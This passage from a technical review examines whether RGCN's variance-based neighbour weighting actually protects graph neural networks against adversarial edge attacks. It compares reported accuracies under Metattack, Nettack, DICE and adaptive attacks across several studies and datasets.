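### Accuracy with the weights switched off

The second test is more direct because it measures accuracy. Zhu and colleagues added random edges to Cora, from 0% to 50% of the number of real edges, and trained RGCN with γ set to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The three nonzero settings, which weight neighbours by variance, were more accurate than γ = 0, and their advantage grew as more edges were added. They report consistent results on the other datasets. The plot's accuracy axis runs from 72% to 84%, so the curves differ by less than 12 points at any noise level.

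This is good evidence that the weights help under random noise, but much weaker evidence that they do so by identifying false neighbours. At the 50% level, the researchers added about 2,700 edges to a graph of 2,708 papers, which gives the average paper two false edges alongside its four real ones. If the edges fall at random, about 86% of papers have at least one false edge. RGCN applies each sender's weight to all of that sender's edges, so it cannot single out the false ones. The senders of random edges also come from the whole graph, regardless of their text, so there is no obvious reason for their first-layer variances to be unusually high.

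The improvement must then have another source. RGCN may learn to discount papers whose words are weak evidence of their class. Such papers do limited harm among neighbours from the same field, but they are less useful when the surrounding messages are already noisy. Training on the noisy graph can also reduce errors by adjusting a second set of weights, which the released code applies to the class scores. Either mechanism would make RGCN more robust without any link between variance and perturbation. Weakening all messages uniformly would not be enough, because a weight that was the same for every node and dimension would scale all the class means and their standard deviations equally, leaving the ranking of the classes unchanged.

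Accuracy falls at large γ, which the researchers tentatively attribute to blocked messages along real edges. This fall would be expected if the variances of useful and harmful neighbours overlap. If useful neighbours all had similarly low variances and harmful ones had high variances, a larger γ would mostly remove harmful messages and would be less likely to reduce accuracy.

### Disagreement between neighbours does not raise the variance

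The aggregation rule computes a paper's new variance from its neighbours' variances and degrees alone, without using their means. When an attacker connects a paper to one from another field, the new neighbour's message conflicts with the others, but this conflict does not itself increase the paper's variance. The idea that Gaussians absorb the effects of abnormal edges seems to depend on such an increase.

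Consider six messages of variance 0.1, each with a degree factor of 1/6. At γ = 1, the aggregated variance is 0.014 whether all six have a mean of +1, or four have a mean of +1 and two have a mean of −1. A different rule could register the conflict. If the model treated the six messages as a mixture, meaning that the node's value is equally likely to come from any one of them, the variance would include the spread between the means:

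$$0.1 + \Big(1 - \big(\tfrac13\big)^2\Big) \approx 0.99$$

The mixture rule gives a variance of 0.1 when all six messages agree, so disagreement raises the variance almost tenfold. RGCN instead uses the rule for adding independent Gaussians, under which two low-variance messages with very different means produce a low-variance result with a mean between them.

Later steps do not reliably correct this. RGCN multiplies the aggregated variances by a learned matrix, but this step also uses no information about the means. It cannot recover the neighbours' original variances either, because the amount a neighbour passes on rises and then falls as its variance increases. At γ = 1, a neighbour with variance 0.1 and one with variance 1.43 both pass on 0.082. This matters only if some variances exceed 0.5, and the averages in Zhu and colleagues' plot are well below that.

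### Attackers choose confident neighbours

A false neighbour that clearly belongs to a different class from the target node is useful to an attacker. It is also difficult for RGCN to handle because the model's weights do not compare the two nodes joined by an edge.

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined which nodes effective attacks use. They attacked 1,000 test nodes per dataset and could add up to as many edges to each target as it already had. Two of their methods, NMA and NMAB, first rank possible neighbours by degree and by the difference between their predicted classes and the target's. The methods then choose the edges to top candidates that most reduce the probability of the target's true class. They succeeded on 91% to 98% of targets. The table gives the average degree of the chosen nodes and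 a GCN's average confidence in its predictions for them.

| Dataset | Degree, NMA | Degree, NMAB | Confidence, NMA | Confidence, NMAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.66 | 1.94 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Citeseer | 1.60 | 1.75 | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| Pubmed | 1.15 | 1.22 | 99.6% | 99.5% |

At most 1% of the nodes that the attacker chose belonged to the target's own class. On Cora and Pubmed, the GCN's predictions for these nodes had almost full confidence. If RGCN's variances behave like ordinary uncertainty, these nodes will have low variances and keep most of their weight. Otherwise, the original reason for expecting high variances at perturbed nodes no longer holds.

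The evidence is indirect because Fang and colleagues measured a GCN's confidence, not RGCN's variances. Their ranking also favours confident nodes by design. It scores each candidate by the cross-entropy between its predicted class probabilities and the target's, which is largest when the candidate's prediction gives almost no probability to the target's class. The high confidence therefore shows that confident neighbours make effective attacks, but not that every attacker will choose them.

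*GUARD* (2022), a paper on defending many nodes at once, also found a preference for low-degree nodes. In the three other gradient-based attacks it examined, most of the nodes attached to targets had a degree of two or less, and the attacks reused a small set of nodes. A weight that belongs to the sender is best suited to this pattern. If a few poorly connected nodes supply many of the false edges, RGCN could suppress those nodes everywhere and lose few genuine messages.

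RGCN would still need to give perturbed neighbours high variances. The first-layer variances contain no information about degree, but the second set of weights in the released code depends on it. Suppose all papers have the same first-layer variance, and an attacker connects a paper with one edge to a target with 11 neighbours, while every other paper has four edges. After propagation, the false neighbour's variance is about 16% higher than that of the target's genuine neighbours. At γ = 1 the difference is at most 0.005, although the learned matrix can enlarge it. The false edge also makes the false neighbour harder to identify, because it raises that paper's degree, which cuts its propagated variance by 42%.

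### Uncertainty as a warning sign in other models

Models that measure uncertainty differently have had more success. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed one called UAG in *Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks*. Like RGCN, UAG gives uncertain nodes exponentially smaller weights, but they criticise RGCN for ignoring uncertainty in the model's weights and in the structure of the graph. UAG estimates uncertainty in the model's weights by running a GCN repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the predictions vary. It estimates uncertainty in the graph by training a GCN to predict how many different classes occur near each node.

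Accuracy fell as either kind of uncertainty rose. Nodes with many classes nearby were also harder to classify, both on the clean graph and after DICE or Metattack had changed 20% of the edges. Unlike RGCN's variance, this measure responds directly to conflict in a neighbourhood. UAG was more accurate than RGCN under random edges, DICE and Metattack on all three citation networks, which supports the general idea of using uncertainty as a defence.

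But a relation between uncertainty and errors does not identify an attack, because mixed neighbourhoods are common in clean graphs too. About a fifth of Cora's edges, or roughly 1,100, join papers from different classes. If an attacker adds 5% more edges, all of them between classes, there will still be about four genuine cross-class edges for each false one. Feng and colleagues also tested edge weights fixed in advance, which contained no information about uncertainty, and found that lower weights preserved accuracy better under attack. Part of UAG's advantage may therefore come from weaker message passing in general.

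*Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) is the most relevant independent study of uncertainty, and it included RGCN among 13 comparison models. It separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant evidence. It measures the aleatoric kind by how evenly a model spreads its predicted probabilities over the classes. Perturbing random edges increased aleatoric uncertainty in all models, including those with no defence, so this effect is not specific to Gaussian representations.

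Whether a model estimates uncertainty before or after aggregation also matters. Stadler and colleagues replaced the features of individual papers in Cora ML with random words and tested how well uncertainty distinguished the altered papers from the originals. Their model's epistemic uncertainty scored 89% when it used only a paper's features, where 50% is chance. After aggregation it scored 55%, and the best comparison model in their main results reached 66%. RGCN's first-layer variance also depends only on a paper's features, so it might in principle detect strange text, but not a structural perturbation.

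RGCN's first layer is also not designed to detect unusual text. Stadler and colleagues used an explicit model of which features are common, while RGCN multiplies the features by a matrix and replaces negative results with zero. A paper with unfamiliar words can therefore receive a variance of zero and full weight. Some GNNs in the study failed similarly. With more extreme random features, one scored 0.3%, meaning that it almost always assigned lower uncertainty to the altered paper than to the original.

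### Could the noise help without identifying anything?

The random noise in RGCN's class scores may account for some of its robustness, even if the model has no information about which edges are false. During training, the true class must score highest despite the noise, which favours a wider gap between the class scores. If two scores each have a variance of 0.1, their average gap must be about 1.4 for the right class to win in 99.9% of draws. A false edge that reduces the gap by 1 would then leave the average prediction correct, but would reverse a gap of 0.5.

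*A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives some theoretical support for this kind of regularisation. It proposes adding Gaussian noise during both training and prediction, and proves a bound that links the noise to robustness against structural perturbations within a given budget. The bound covers models that classify whole graphs using a noise scale set by the user, whereas RGCN classifies nodes and learns its noise scale, so the bound does not directly apply to RGCN.

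Training could also undermine the benefit by shrinking the second variance matrix until little noise remains in the class scores. The classification loss favours small output variances, and no KL penalty on them counteracts this. Too much noise would be harmful too, because it obscures the differences between classes.

Zhu and colleagues' test with γ = 0 can separate this effect from that of the weighting, because it removes the variance-based weights but keeps RGCN's Gaussian representations, sampling noise and KL penalty. The improvement from γ = 0 to γ = 1 therefore comes from the weighting, while a difference between a GCN and RGCN with γ = 0 would come from the rest of the design. The researchers plotted both models on Cora under the same kind of random noise, but in separate figures, and did not discuss how they compare.

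## How much accuracy does RGCN keep under standard attacks?

Zhu and colleagues reported in 2019 that RGCN beat the GCN under every attack they tried. However, in 57 comparisons on attacked graphs from three later studies, RGCN was more accurate than the GCN in 28 and less accurate in 29. RGCN keeps most of its accuracy under mild attacks, but so does an undefended GCN. Under the strongest global attacks on Cora, both models lose at least 30 percentage points of accuracy.

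Researchers usually compute Nettack, Metattack and PGD attacks against a GCN or a simplified version of one, then test RGCN on the resulting graph. These attacks should hurt the GCN most, which gives RGCN an advantage, so an even record against the GCN is less impressive than it looks. DICE and random edges favour neither model.

### The 2019 experiments

Zhu and colleagues compared RGCN with GCN and the graph attention network (GAT) on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, averaging the results over ten runs. GAT learns a separate weight for each pair of connected nodes.

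For the global attack, the RGCN researchers added random edges, from 10% to 100% of the number of real ones, and trained each model on the noisy graph. They wrote that they knew of no publicly available global attack, although their reference list includes the paper that introduced Metattack. RGCN was more accurate than GCN and GAT at every noise level on all three datasets. GAT had the best clean accuracy on Cora and Citeseer, but its accuracy fell rapidly as the noise increased.

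RGCN's accuracy under attack appears only as curves, so exact values are not available. The lower ends of the accuracy axes are 60% for Cora, 50% for Citeseer and 66% for Pubmed, so RGCN lost at most about 23, 21 and 13 points respectively, even with as many false edges as real ones. On Cora, it was 1.3 points ahead of the GCN before any attack, which may account for part of its lead there.

RGCN was the most accurate of the three models in every case under the targeted attacks, which were RL-S2V and the direct and influence versions of Nettack. Zhu and colleagues retrained the models after Nettack but not after RL-S2V. They allowed up to ten changes per target, but for direct Nettack they showed only the first five because all three models did too badly after that. Influence attacks did less damage than direct ones.

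Zhu and colleagues said they targeted only nodes with more than ten edges because attacks should be hard to notice and well-connected nodes tend to be more valuable. This choice also makes the attacks easier to defend against, since a defence that only slightly weakens false messages is most likely to work when genuine ones still outnumber them. A node with 11 neighbours aggregates 12 messages, including its own. If an attacker adds five edges, 5 of its 17 messages are false, or 29%. For a node with two neighbours, the share would be 5 of 8, or 63%.

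### Metattack at rising budgets

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, published the first detailed table of RGCN's accuracy under Metattack. RGCN was a baseline for their own defence, Pro-GNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph and a GCN at the same time. They kept only the largest connected component of each graph and randomly split its nodes into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They poisoned each graph, trained the models on it and averaged the results of ten runs.

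The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the GCN first and RGCN second. Bold marks the cases where RGCN was ahead.

| Edges changed | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.6 / **77.4** | 70.9 / 70.5 | 73.1 / **74.3** | 83.1 / 81.1 |
| 10% | 70.4 / **72.2** | 67.6 / **67.7** | 70.7 / **71.0** | 81.2 / 77.5 |
| 15% | 65.1 / **66.8** | 64.5 / **65.7** | 65.0 / **67.3** | 78.7 / 73.9 |
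| 20% | 59.6 / 59.3 | 62.0 / **62.5** | 51.3 / **59.9** | 77.4 / 71.2 |
| 25% | 47.5 / **50.5** | 56.9 / 55.4 | 49.2 / **56.0** | 75.5 / 68.0 |

RGCN was more accurate than the GCN in 12 of the 20 comparisons, but its average lead was only 0.1 points because large losses on Pubmed offset large gains on Polblogs. Five of the gaps are smaller than twice their standard error, estimated from the spread over the ten runs. Of the other 15, nine favour RGCN and six favour the GCN.

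On Cora, RGCN led the GCN by one to three percentage points at most attack budgets. Changing 10% of the edges, about 507, reduced the GCN's accuracy to 70.4%. Interpolating between the table's rows suggests that RGCN would fall to the same accuracy at about 11.7%, or 593 edges, so an attacker would need fewer than 90 additional changes to cancel its lead.

### Would ignoring the graph work better?

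Jin and colleagues also trained the GCN with all edges removed, so that it classified each node by its features alone. Structural perturbations cannot affect this model, which makes it a useful minimum standard for a defence. Its accuracy was 62.1% on Cora, 63.8% on Citeseer, 84.1% on Pubmed and 51.8% on Polblogs.

With 25% of edges changed, RGCN's accuracy was lower than that of a model that ignores edges by 11.6 points on Cora, 8.4 on Citeseer and 16.2 on Pubmed. On Cora and Citeseer, both RGCN and the undefended GCN were still ahead of the edge-free model at 15% but behind it at 20%. On Pubmed, both were already behind at 5%. At every budget tested where the GCN did worse than the edge-free model, RGCN did too.

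Polblogs is different because its nodes have no text, so the model without edges had nothing to learn from. It reached 51.8% accuracy, close to guessing between two classes. RGCN also had its largest lead on this dataset, 8.6 points at the 20% budget.

A possible reason is that Jin and colleagues filled in the missing features with an identity matrix, which gives each blog a unique feature. RGCN's first layer then learns a separate set of variances for each blog, so training can raise the variance of a single blog. On a citation network, raising the variance of one misleading paper also raises that of papers with similar words. Replacing Cora's text features with an identity matrix would be a simple test of this explanation, although it would also reduce accuracy for other reasons.

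The losses on Pubmed are harder to explain. RGCN's deficit against the GCN grew steadily with the attack budget, from 2.0 to 7.6 points, so the attack harmed RGCN more. GAT did even worse, with 65.4% accuracy at the highest budget. Both models learn how much weight to give neighbours, and poisoned training data may have corrupted those weights. The GCN's weights are fixed and depend only on node degrees. However, this would not explain why both models beat the GCN on Cora at the same budget.

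Jin and colleagues also repeated the 2019 tests with Nettack and random edges, again using targets of degree above ten, and published the results as curves. On Citeseer, with five changes per target, they reported that Pro-GNN scored 23 points above the GCN and 11 points above the other defences, so RGCN's lead over the GCN there was at most about 12 points.

### Five attacks on five graphs

The most recent of the three studies is the least favourable to RGCN. Jia and colleagues tested it in 2026 as a competitor to KCES, a filter that deletes suspicious edges before a model trains. They ran the attacks and the competing defences with the DeepRobust library and applied every attack before training. The global attacks could change up to 25% of the edges. Their random attack added and deleted edges, whereas Zhu and colleagues only added them. For Nettack, they kept the earlier rule of targeting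 nodes with more than ten edges, and changed those nodes' own edges.

All models had two layers and trained for up to 200 epochs. The table again gives the GCN's accuracy first and RGCN's second.

| Dataset | Random | DICE | Min-max | Metattack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.6 / 74.6 | 76.2 / 73.6 | 60.7 / 59.8 | 53.1 / 51.4 | 57.8 / **59.0** |
| Citeseer | 70.4 / 67.1 | 67.7 / 66.2 | 66.3 / 61.0 | 57.6 / 56.8 | 52.4 / 49.2 |
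| Pubmed | 84.1 / 83.8 | 81.7 / 81.4 | 55.7 / 54.6 | 46.1 / 46.0 | 66.7 / **72.6** |
| Polblogs | 81.3 / **82.2** | 71.5 / 71.2 | 70.1 / **82.1** | 63.1 / 62.7 | 92.6 / **93.2** |
| Flickr | 62.8 / 62.4 | 51.7 / 47.3 | 14.6 / **27.1** | 36.9 / 31.7 | 38.8 / **59.9** |

RGCN beat the GCN in only 7 of the 25 comparisons. It still led by 0.8 points on average, because three of its wins were very large: 21.1 points on Flickr under Nettack, 12.6 on Flickr under min-max and 12.0 on Polblogs under min-max. In the median comparison, it trailed by 0.4 points. Ten of the gaps were smaller than one point, and the GCN won ten of the other 15 comparisons.

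On the three citation networks that Zhu and colleagues used, RGCN was less accurate in all 12 comparisons under global attacks. These attacks include random edge changes, where the 2019 curves show RGCN ahead throughout. Under random changes, RGCN trailed by about three points on Cora and Citeseer and by 0.4 points on Pubmed. Random changes are not optimised against any model, so differences in how well the attacks transfer cannot explain the reversal.

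### How much do the Nettack wins count?

Nettack is the only attack in this study under which RGCN usually won. However, these results cover only the targeted nodes, and there seem to have been few of them. On Cora, the unrounded accuracies of 57.83% and 59.04% match 48 and 49 correct out of 83, and several other models' scores under Nettack also fit a total of 83. On Citeseer, 52.38% and 49.21% match 33 and 31 out of 63. If 83 and 63 were the numbers of targets, RGCN won on Cora by one node and lost on Citeseer by two.

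The winning margin is larger on Pubmed, where the accuracies are consistent with 124 and 135 correct predictions out of 186, a difference of 11 nodes. On Polblogs the gap was only 0.6 points and both models stayed above 92%, so Nettack barely tested the defence there.

Small target sets could also affect the 2019 curves. If 83 targets came from the usual 80% test share of Cora, about 2,000 papers, then a test set of 1,000 would contain roughly 40. Each node would then change the measured accuracy by more than two percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces the effect of randomness in training, but not of having so few targets.

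### The odd results on Flickr

Two of RGCN's three large wins were on Flickr, but the results on that dataset are erratic. RGCN scored 39.6% on the clean graph and 62.4% after random changes to a quarter of the edges. The GCN's accuracy also rose, from 56.2% to 62.8%. Some improvement is plausible, because Flickr has little homophily and deleting edges can help, but RGCN's gain of almost 23 points is hard to explain this way. Unstable training or a difference in settings between the two runs would be a simpler explanation.

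RGCN's 59.9% accuracy under Nettack is also above its clean accuracy, but that comparison means little because the targets are a selected group of well-connected users. RGCN's accuracy on those users before the attack would show how much it kept. Without that figure, the 21-point lead could reflect an advantage RGCN already had on well-connected nodes.

### What happens when a filter runs first?

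Jia and colleagues also used KCES to filter edges from Cora before training six other models, including RGCN. Filtering generally maintained or improved accuracy, with the clearest gains under Nettack, min-max and Metattack. This is indirect evidence that RGCN's weights don't suppress most false messages, because if they did, deleting the edges that carry them shouldn't improve accuracy much.

However, part of the gain from deleting the false edges could come from correcting the target's degree count rather than from blocking messages that RGCN had missed. Even perfect variance-based weights would leave the false edges in that count, which weakens the genuine messages. Deleting the edges restores those messages to full strength.

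### A more favourable comparison

Abbahaddou's doctoral thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2025), reported better results for RGCN. The relevant chapter proposes GCORN, a GCN whose learned matrices stay close to orthonormal, which limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its input. GCORN is mainly a defence against altered node features, but one table compares it with other models under three structural attacks in which the attacker could change 10% of the edges. The thesis appeared online in February 2026, but a conference paper on GCORN dates from 2024, so these experiments are probably older than those of Jia and colleagues.

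| Dataset | Metattack | PGD | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.0 / 69.2 | 76.7 / 72.0 | 74.9 / **79.6** |
| Citeseer | 63.2 / **68.9** | 67.8 / 62.2 | 64.1 / **68.7** |
| Pubmed | 60.7 / **65.1** | 75.3 / **78.6** | 79.4 / **79.8** |
| Cora ML | 73.1 / **77.1** | 76.9 / **77.5** | 78.3 / **80.1** |

RGCN won 9 of the 12 comparisons, with an average lead of 1.3 points. It won all four under DICE, although it lost all five under that attack in Jia and colleagues' experiments. It lost under Metattack on Cora and under PGD on Cora and Citeseer, each time by between 3.8 and 5.6 points.

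### Wins and losses in the three studies

The next table counts wins and losses for RGCN against the GCN, with wins first. PGD shares a row with min-max, its poisoning variant.

| Attack | Jin and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Abbahaddou | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 12–8 | 0–5 | 3–1 | 15–14 |
| PGD or min-max | | 2–3 | 2–2 | 4–5 |
| DICE | | 0–5 | 4–0 | 4–5 |
| Random changes | | 1–4 | | 1–4 |
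| Nettack | | 4–1 | | 4–1 |
| **Total** | **12–8** | **7–18** | **9–3** | **28–29** |

RGCN's win–loss record was 8–2 on Polblogs, 3–0 on Cora ML, 6–7 on Cora, 5–8 on Citeseer, 4–9 on Pubmed and 2–3 on Flickr. It won more often than it lost in both studies that used Polblogs. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, which all three studies used, it won more often in some studies and lost more often in others.

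These totals are only a rough guide because they count a lead of 0.2 points as much as one of 20. They also give extra weight to Jin and colleagues' Metattack results, since the five budgets on each dataset are versions of the same experiment. Counting only the 25% budget would change that study's record to 2–2 and the overall record to 18–23.

The comparison is more informative when limited to the seven cases in which two studies applied Metattack to the same dataset with the same nominal budget. The table shows RGCN's accuracy lead over the GCN in percentage points, with negative values where RGCN was behind.

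| Dataset and budget | Jin and colleagues | Other study |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, 10% | +1.8 | −3.8 (Abbahaddou) |
| Citeseer, 10% | +0.2 | +5.7 (Abbahaddou) |
| Pubmed, 10% | −3.7 | +4.4 (Abbahaddou) |
| Cora, 25% | +3.0 | −1.8 (Jia and colleagues) |
| Citeseer, 25% | −1.6 | −0.8 (Jia and colleagues) |
| Polblogs, 25% | +6.8 | −0.4 (Jia and colleagues) |
| Pubmed, 25% | −7.6 | −0.1 (Jia and colleagues) |

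The studies find the same model more accurate in only three of the seven cases. On Pubmed at 10%, their estimates of RGCN's lead differ by about eight points, which is more than most of the leads. The reported standard deviations do not capture this difference because they measure variation within one experimental set-up. One table is therefore not enough to determine whether RGCN beats a GCN under Metattack.

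### The same attack can differ in strength

The accuracy of the undefended GCN gives a rough measure of how strong an attack was. With 25% of Pubmed's edges changed by Metattack, Jin and colleagues measured a GCN accuracy of 75.5%, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, measured 70.5%, and Jia and colleagues measured 46.1%. Abbahaddou found 60.7% with an attack budget of only 10%. Different data splits can explain some of this variation, but they are unlikely to explain the gap of almost 30 points between Jin's and Jia's results.

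One known difference is that Jin and colleagues used a faster, approximate version of Metattack on Pubmed to save time and memory. Under this weaker attack, the GCN kept most of its accuracy and RGCN scored well below it. The stronger attack used by Jia and colleagues reduced both models to about 46%, so the two nearly tied, but both had failed. A model that ignored the edges would probably have done far better, since such a model scored 84.1% in the earlier study.

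In the 2019 global tests, adding as many random edges as there were real ones left every model above 60% accuracy on Cora. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, Metattack brought the GCN below 48% with only a quarter as many changes. The 2019 tests therefore showed resistance to a large amount of random noise, but not to an attacker who chooses edges well.

### Targets and labels

RGCN may do better under Nettack than under global attacks because of which nodes are targeted. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, it won four of five comparisons under Nettack and three of 20 under the other attacks. The Nettack targets all had more than ten edges, while accuracy under a global attack is measured over the whole test set. Xue and colleagues describe nodes with few edges as inherently vulnerable because they have little neighbourhood information. RGCN may protect well-connected nodes slightly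 and do nothing for nodes with few edges, which are much more common in citation networks. Reporting accuracy by degree under a single attack would separate the effect of the targets from that of the attack method.

The number of training labels could matter too. Zhu and colleagues trained on 20 labels per class. Abbahaddou used the splits supplied with the datasets, which normally also have 20 labels per class for Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Jin and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes, and Jia and colleagues apparently did the same. On those three datasets, RGCN won six of nine comparisons in Abbahaddou's thesis but only nine of 30 in the Jin and Jia studies.

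One plausible reason for such a pattern is that RGCN's noise and KL penalty discourage overfitting, which is a greater danger with 60 labels on Pubmed than with nearly 2,000. Its advantage in 2019 might then have come partly from learning better with few labels, rather than from resisting attacks. The evidence is mixed, however, because in the thesis RGCN lost to the GCN by about four points on Cora under both Metattack and PGD. The studies also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the number of labels.

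### Settings and the people who choose them

Zhu and colleagues compared several values of γ and of the two penalties for RGCN, but used the default optimisation settings for the GCN and GAT. This favours the new model, even if unintentionally.

The later studies used RGCN as a baseline to compare with their own methods. Jin and colleagues tried four hidden sizes for it, from 16 to 128, and did not list γ among the settings they tuned. Jia and colleagues listed a dropout of 0.05 for all five datasets, while Zhu and colleagues had chosen 0.6 for RGCN. Jia and colleagues used each validation set to choose the share of edges that their own filter deleted.

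Researchers who propose a rival defence have little incentive to find the best settings for RGCN. They also have no obvious reason to favour the GCN, since they hope to beat both models. Insufficient tuning is therefore a more likely problem than bias, and it could hurt RGCN more because RGCN has more settings. For instance, a value of γ that worked with 20 labels per class may be a poor choice for a different split. A fair test would tune both models equally on the same attacked graphs.

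Later papers do not always add new evidence, because researchers sometimes reuse old baseline results. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists GCN accuracies of 47.53%, 56.94%, 49.23% and 75.50% on Cora, Citeseer, Polblogs and Pubmed under Metattack at the 25% budget. These match, to the second decimal, the results of Jin and colleagues from six years earlier. Newly trained models would be very unlikely to reproduce all four, so the numbers are almost certainly copies. If other researchers copied the RGCN column the same way, several papers could appear to confirm its performance when only one group had measured it.

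## Does the protection survive an attacker who knows the defence?

An attacker who knows the defence can reduce RGCN to roughly the level of a well-tuned GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues showed this in 2022 by attacking RGCN and six other defences directly.

### Why a transferred attack is an easier test

Transferred attacks usually exploit a GCN's weaknesses. RGCN can therefore outperform a GCN under these attacks even if equally harmful edges exist for RGCN, because the attacks don't search for them.

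*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) reports a typical result. Four attacks on a GCN each changed 10% of the edges in Cora ML, and RGCN was more accurate than the GCN on all four resulting graphs, by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points. These results don't show how accurate RGCN would have been if the attacker had searched for edge changes that damage RGCN.

Researchers in image recognition had met this problem several years earlier. Carlini and Wagner circumvented ten methods for detecting attacks, and a later study broke seven of nine defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 papers on graph defences and found that almost none tested against an adaptive attacker.

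Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. A model's worst-case accuracy is its accuracy on the most harmful graph within the budget, and an attack finds one harmful graph, which may not be the worst:

$$\min_{\|\hat A-A\|_0\le 2\Delta}\mathrm{acc}(\hat A)\;\le\;\mathrm{acc}(\hat A_{\text{found}})$$

A stronger attack search can lower a model's measured accuracy under attack even though the model itself hasn't changed. For example, many global attacks maximise the cross-entropy over all test nodes, which spends part of the budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* reports that a loss focused on correctly classified nodes near the decision boundary doubled the accuracy drop that a simple gradient attack caused in a GCN on Pubmed.

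### What the attacker gains from knowing the variances

Gradient attacks such as PGD rely on calculating how a small change in each possible edge would affect the loss. Some defences make this difficult. SVD-GCN, for instance, replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank version, and the gradients through that step are so unstable that Mujkanovic and colleagues had to design a substitute for it. They took about three days to get a first working attack.

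RGCN consists of matrix multiplications, exponentials and activation functions, all of which have usable gradients, so ordinary gradient-based attacks apply almost unchanged. The random sampling adds noise to the gradients, but an attacker can average over several draws or use the mean class scores.

The calculation for one edge shows how little the attacker has to add. Suppose that the weight a of a new edge between v and u grows gradually from 0. In an evasion attack, the first-layer means and variances stay fixed, so the aggregated mean at v initially changes at the rate

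$$\frac{\partial \mu_{ne(v)}}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=0} = \frac{\mu_u\odot\alpha_u}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_u}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2\tilde d_v}\Big(\mu_{ne(v)}+\frac{\mu_v\odot\alpha_v}{\tilde d_v}\Big)$$

The first term is the message from u. The second is how much v's existing messages weaken as its degree rises. Setting every α to 1 gives the corresponding rate for a GCN-style sum, so the attacker only has to include α, which RGCN already computes.

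That factor changes which edges are attractive to an attacker who knows the defence. If two candidate neighbours have the same mean and degree but variances of 0.1 and 2, the first term is 6.7 times larger for the low-variance candidate at γ = 1. An adaptive attacker therefore picks that candidate, while an attacker who uses a GCN cannot distinguish the two and may use part of the budget on the high-variance one, which RGCN suppresses.

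*GPromptShield* (2026), a paper on a newer defence, explains that most defences rely on a particular property to tell adversarial edges from genuine ones, so an attacker can restrict the search to edges without that property. Against RGCN, the attacker would choose neighbours with low variances. This restriction would do little to weaken the attack if, as the work of Fang and colleagues suggests, many nodes with confident predictions also make harmful neighbours.

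### Attacking seven defences directly

Mujkanovic and colleagues divided the 49 defences into categories and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category. They made the selection before running any experiments. RGCN represented the probabilistic methods.

The evaluation used five random splits each of Cora ML and Citeseer and covered both evasion and poisoning. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Targeted attacks covered 120 nodes per split, 20 from each of six groups with degrees between 1 and 25, and could make up to twice as many changes as the target had edges. This test is harder than the one in the original RGCN paper, which left out every node with ten edges or fewer.

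For each model and budget, the researchers ran several attacks and kept the strongest result. For global evasion, they used PGD and a faster one-step gradient method. For global poisoning, they reused those perturbations and added Metattack and a new attack, Meta-PGD, which applies PGD to gradients traced through training. For targeted evasion, they also tried Nettack and a brute-force search that tests every single-edge change at each step, and they reused those perturbations for targeted poisoning.

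The researchers retuned the defences because several did badly with their published settings. They looked for settings that improved robustness to adaptive attacks while keeping clean accuracy constant. They tuned the GCN baseline in the same way.

### Measuring robustness over all budgets

To compare models without choosing one budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against budget and measured the area under the curve. For global attacks, they needed a sensible place to stop, since accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows. They chose the budget at which a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that ignores the edges, becomes as accurate as the attacked model. Beyond that point, discarding the graph is the better defence. The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is

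$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

where c(b) is the model's accuracy at budget b, a_MLP is the accuracy of the MLP, and b₀ is the budget at which the two are equal. The researchers rescaled the result so that a model no better than the MLP scores 0 and a model with 100% accuracy throughout scores 1.

In an invented example, a model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 85% on the clean graph to the MLP's 65% when 6% of the edges have changed. The area between the model's line and the MLP's is half of 6 × 20, or 60. If the largest budget is 15%, a perfect model has an area of 15 × 35, or 525, so the RAUC is about 0.11. If the model instead reached the MLP's level at a budget of 12%, it would score 0.23. Low scores are therefore normal, even for models that start well above the MLP.

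### RGCN ties with the tuned GCN

Measured robustness was about 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under transferred ones. The average covers the usual targeted and global settings for both datasets, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN, and most of the others had no meaningful effect on robustness.

The next table gives RAUC values for global attacks on Cora ML. In each pair of columns, the attacker computes the perturbation on the GCN in the first and on the model itself in the second.

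| Model | Poisoning, from GCN | Poisoning, adaptive | Evasion, from GCN | Evasion, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (tuned, no defence) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| **RGCN** | **0.15** | **0.11** | **0.28** | **0.22** |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| ProGNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
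| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

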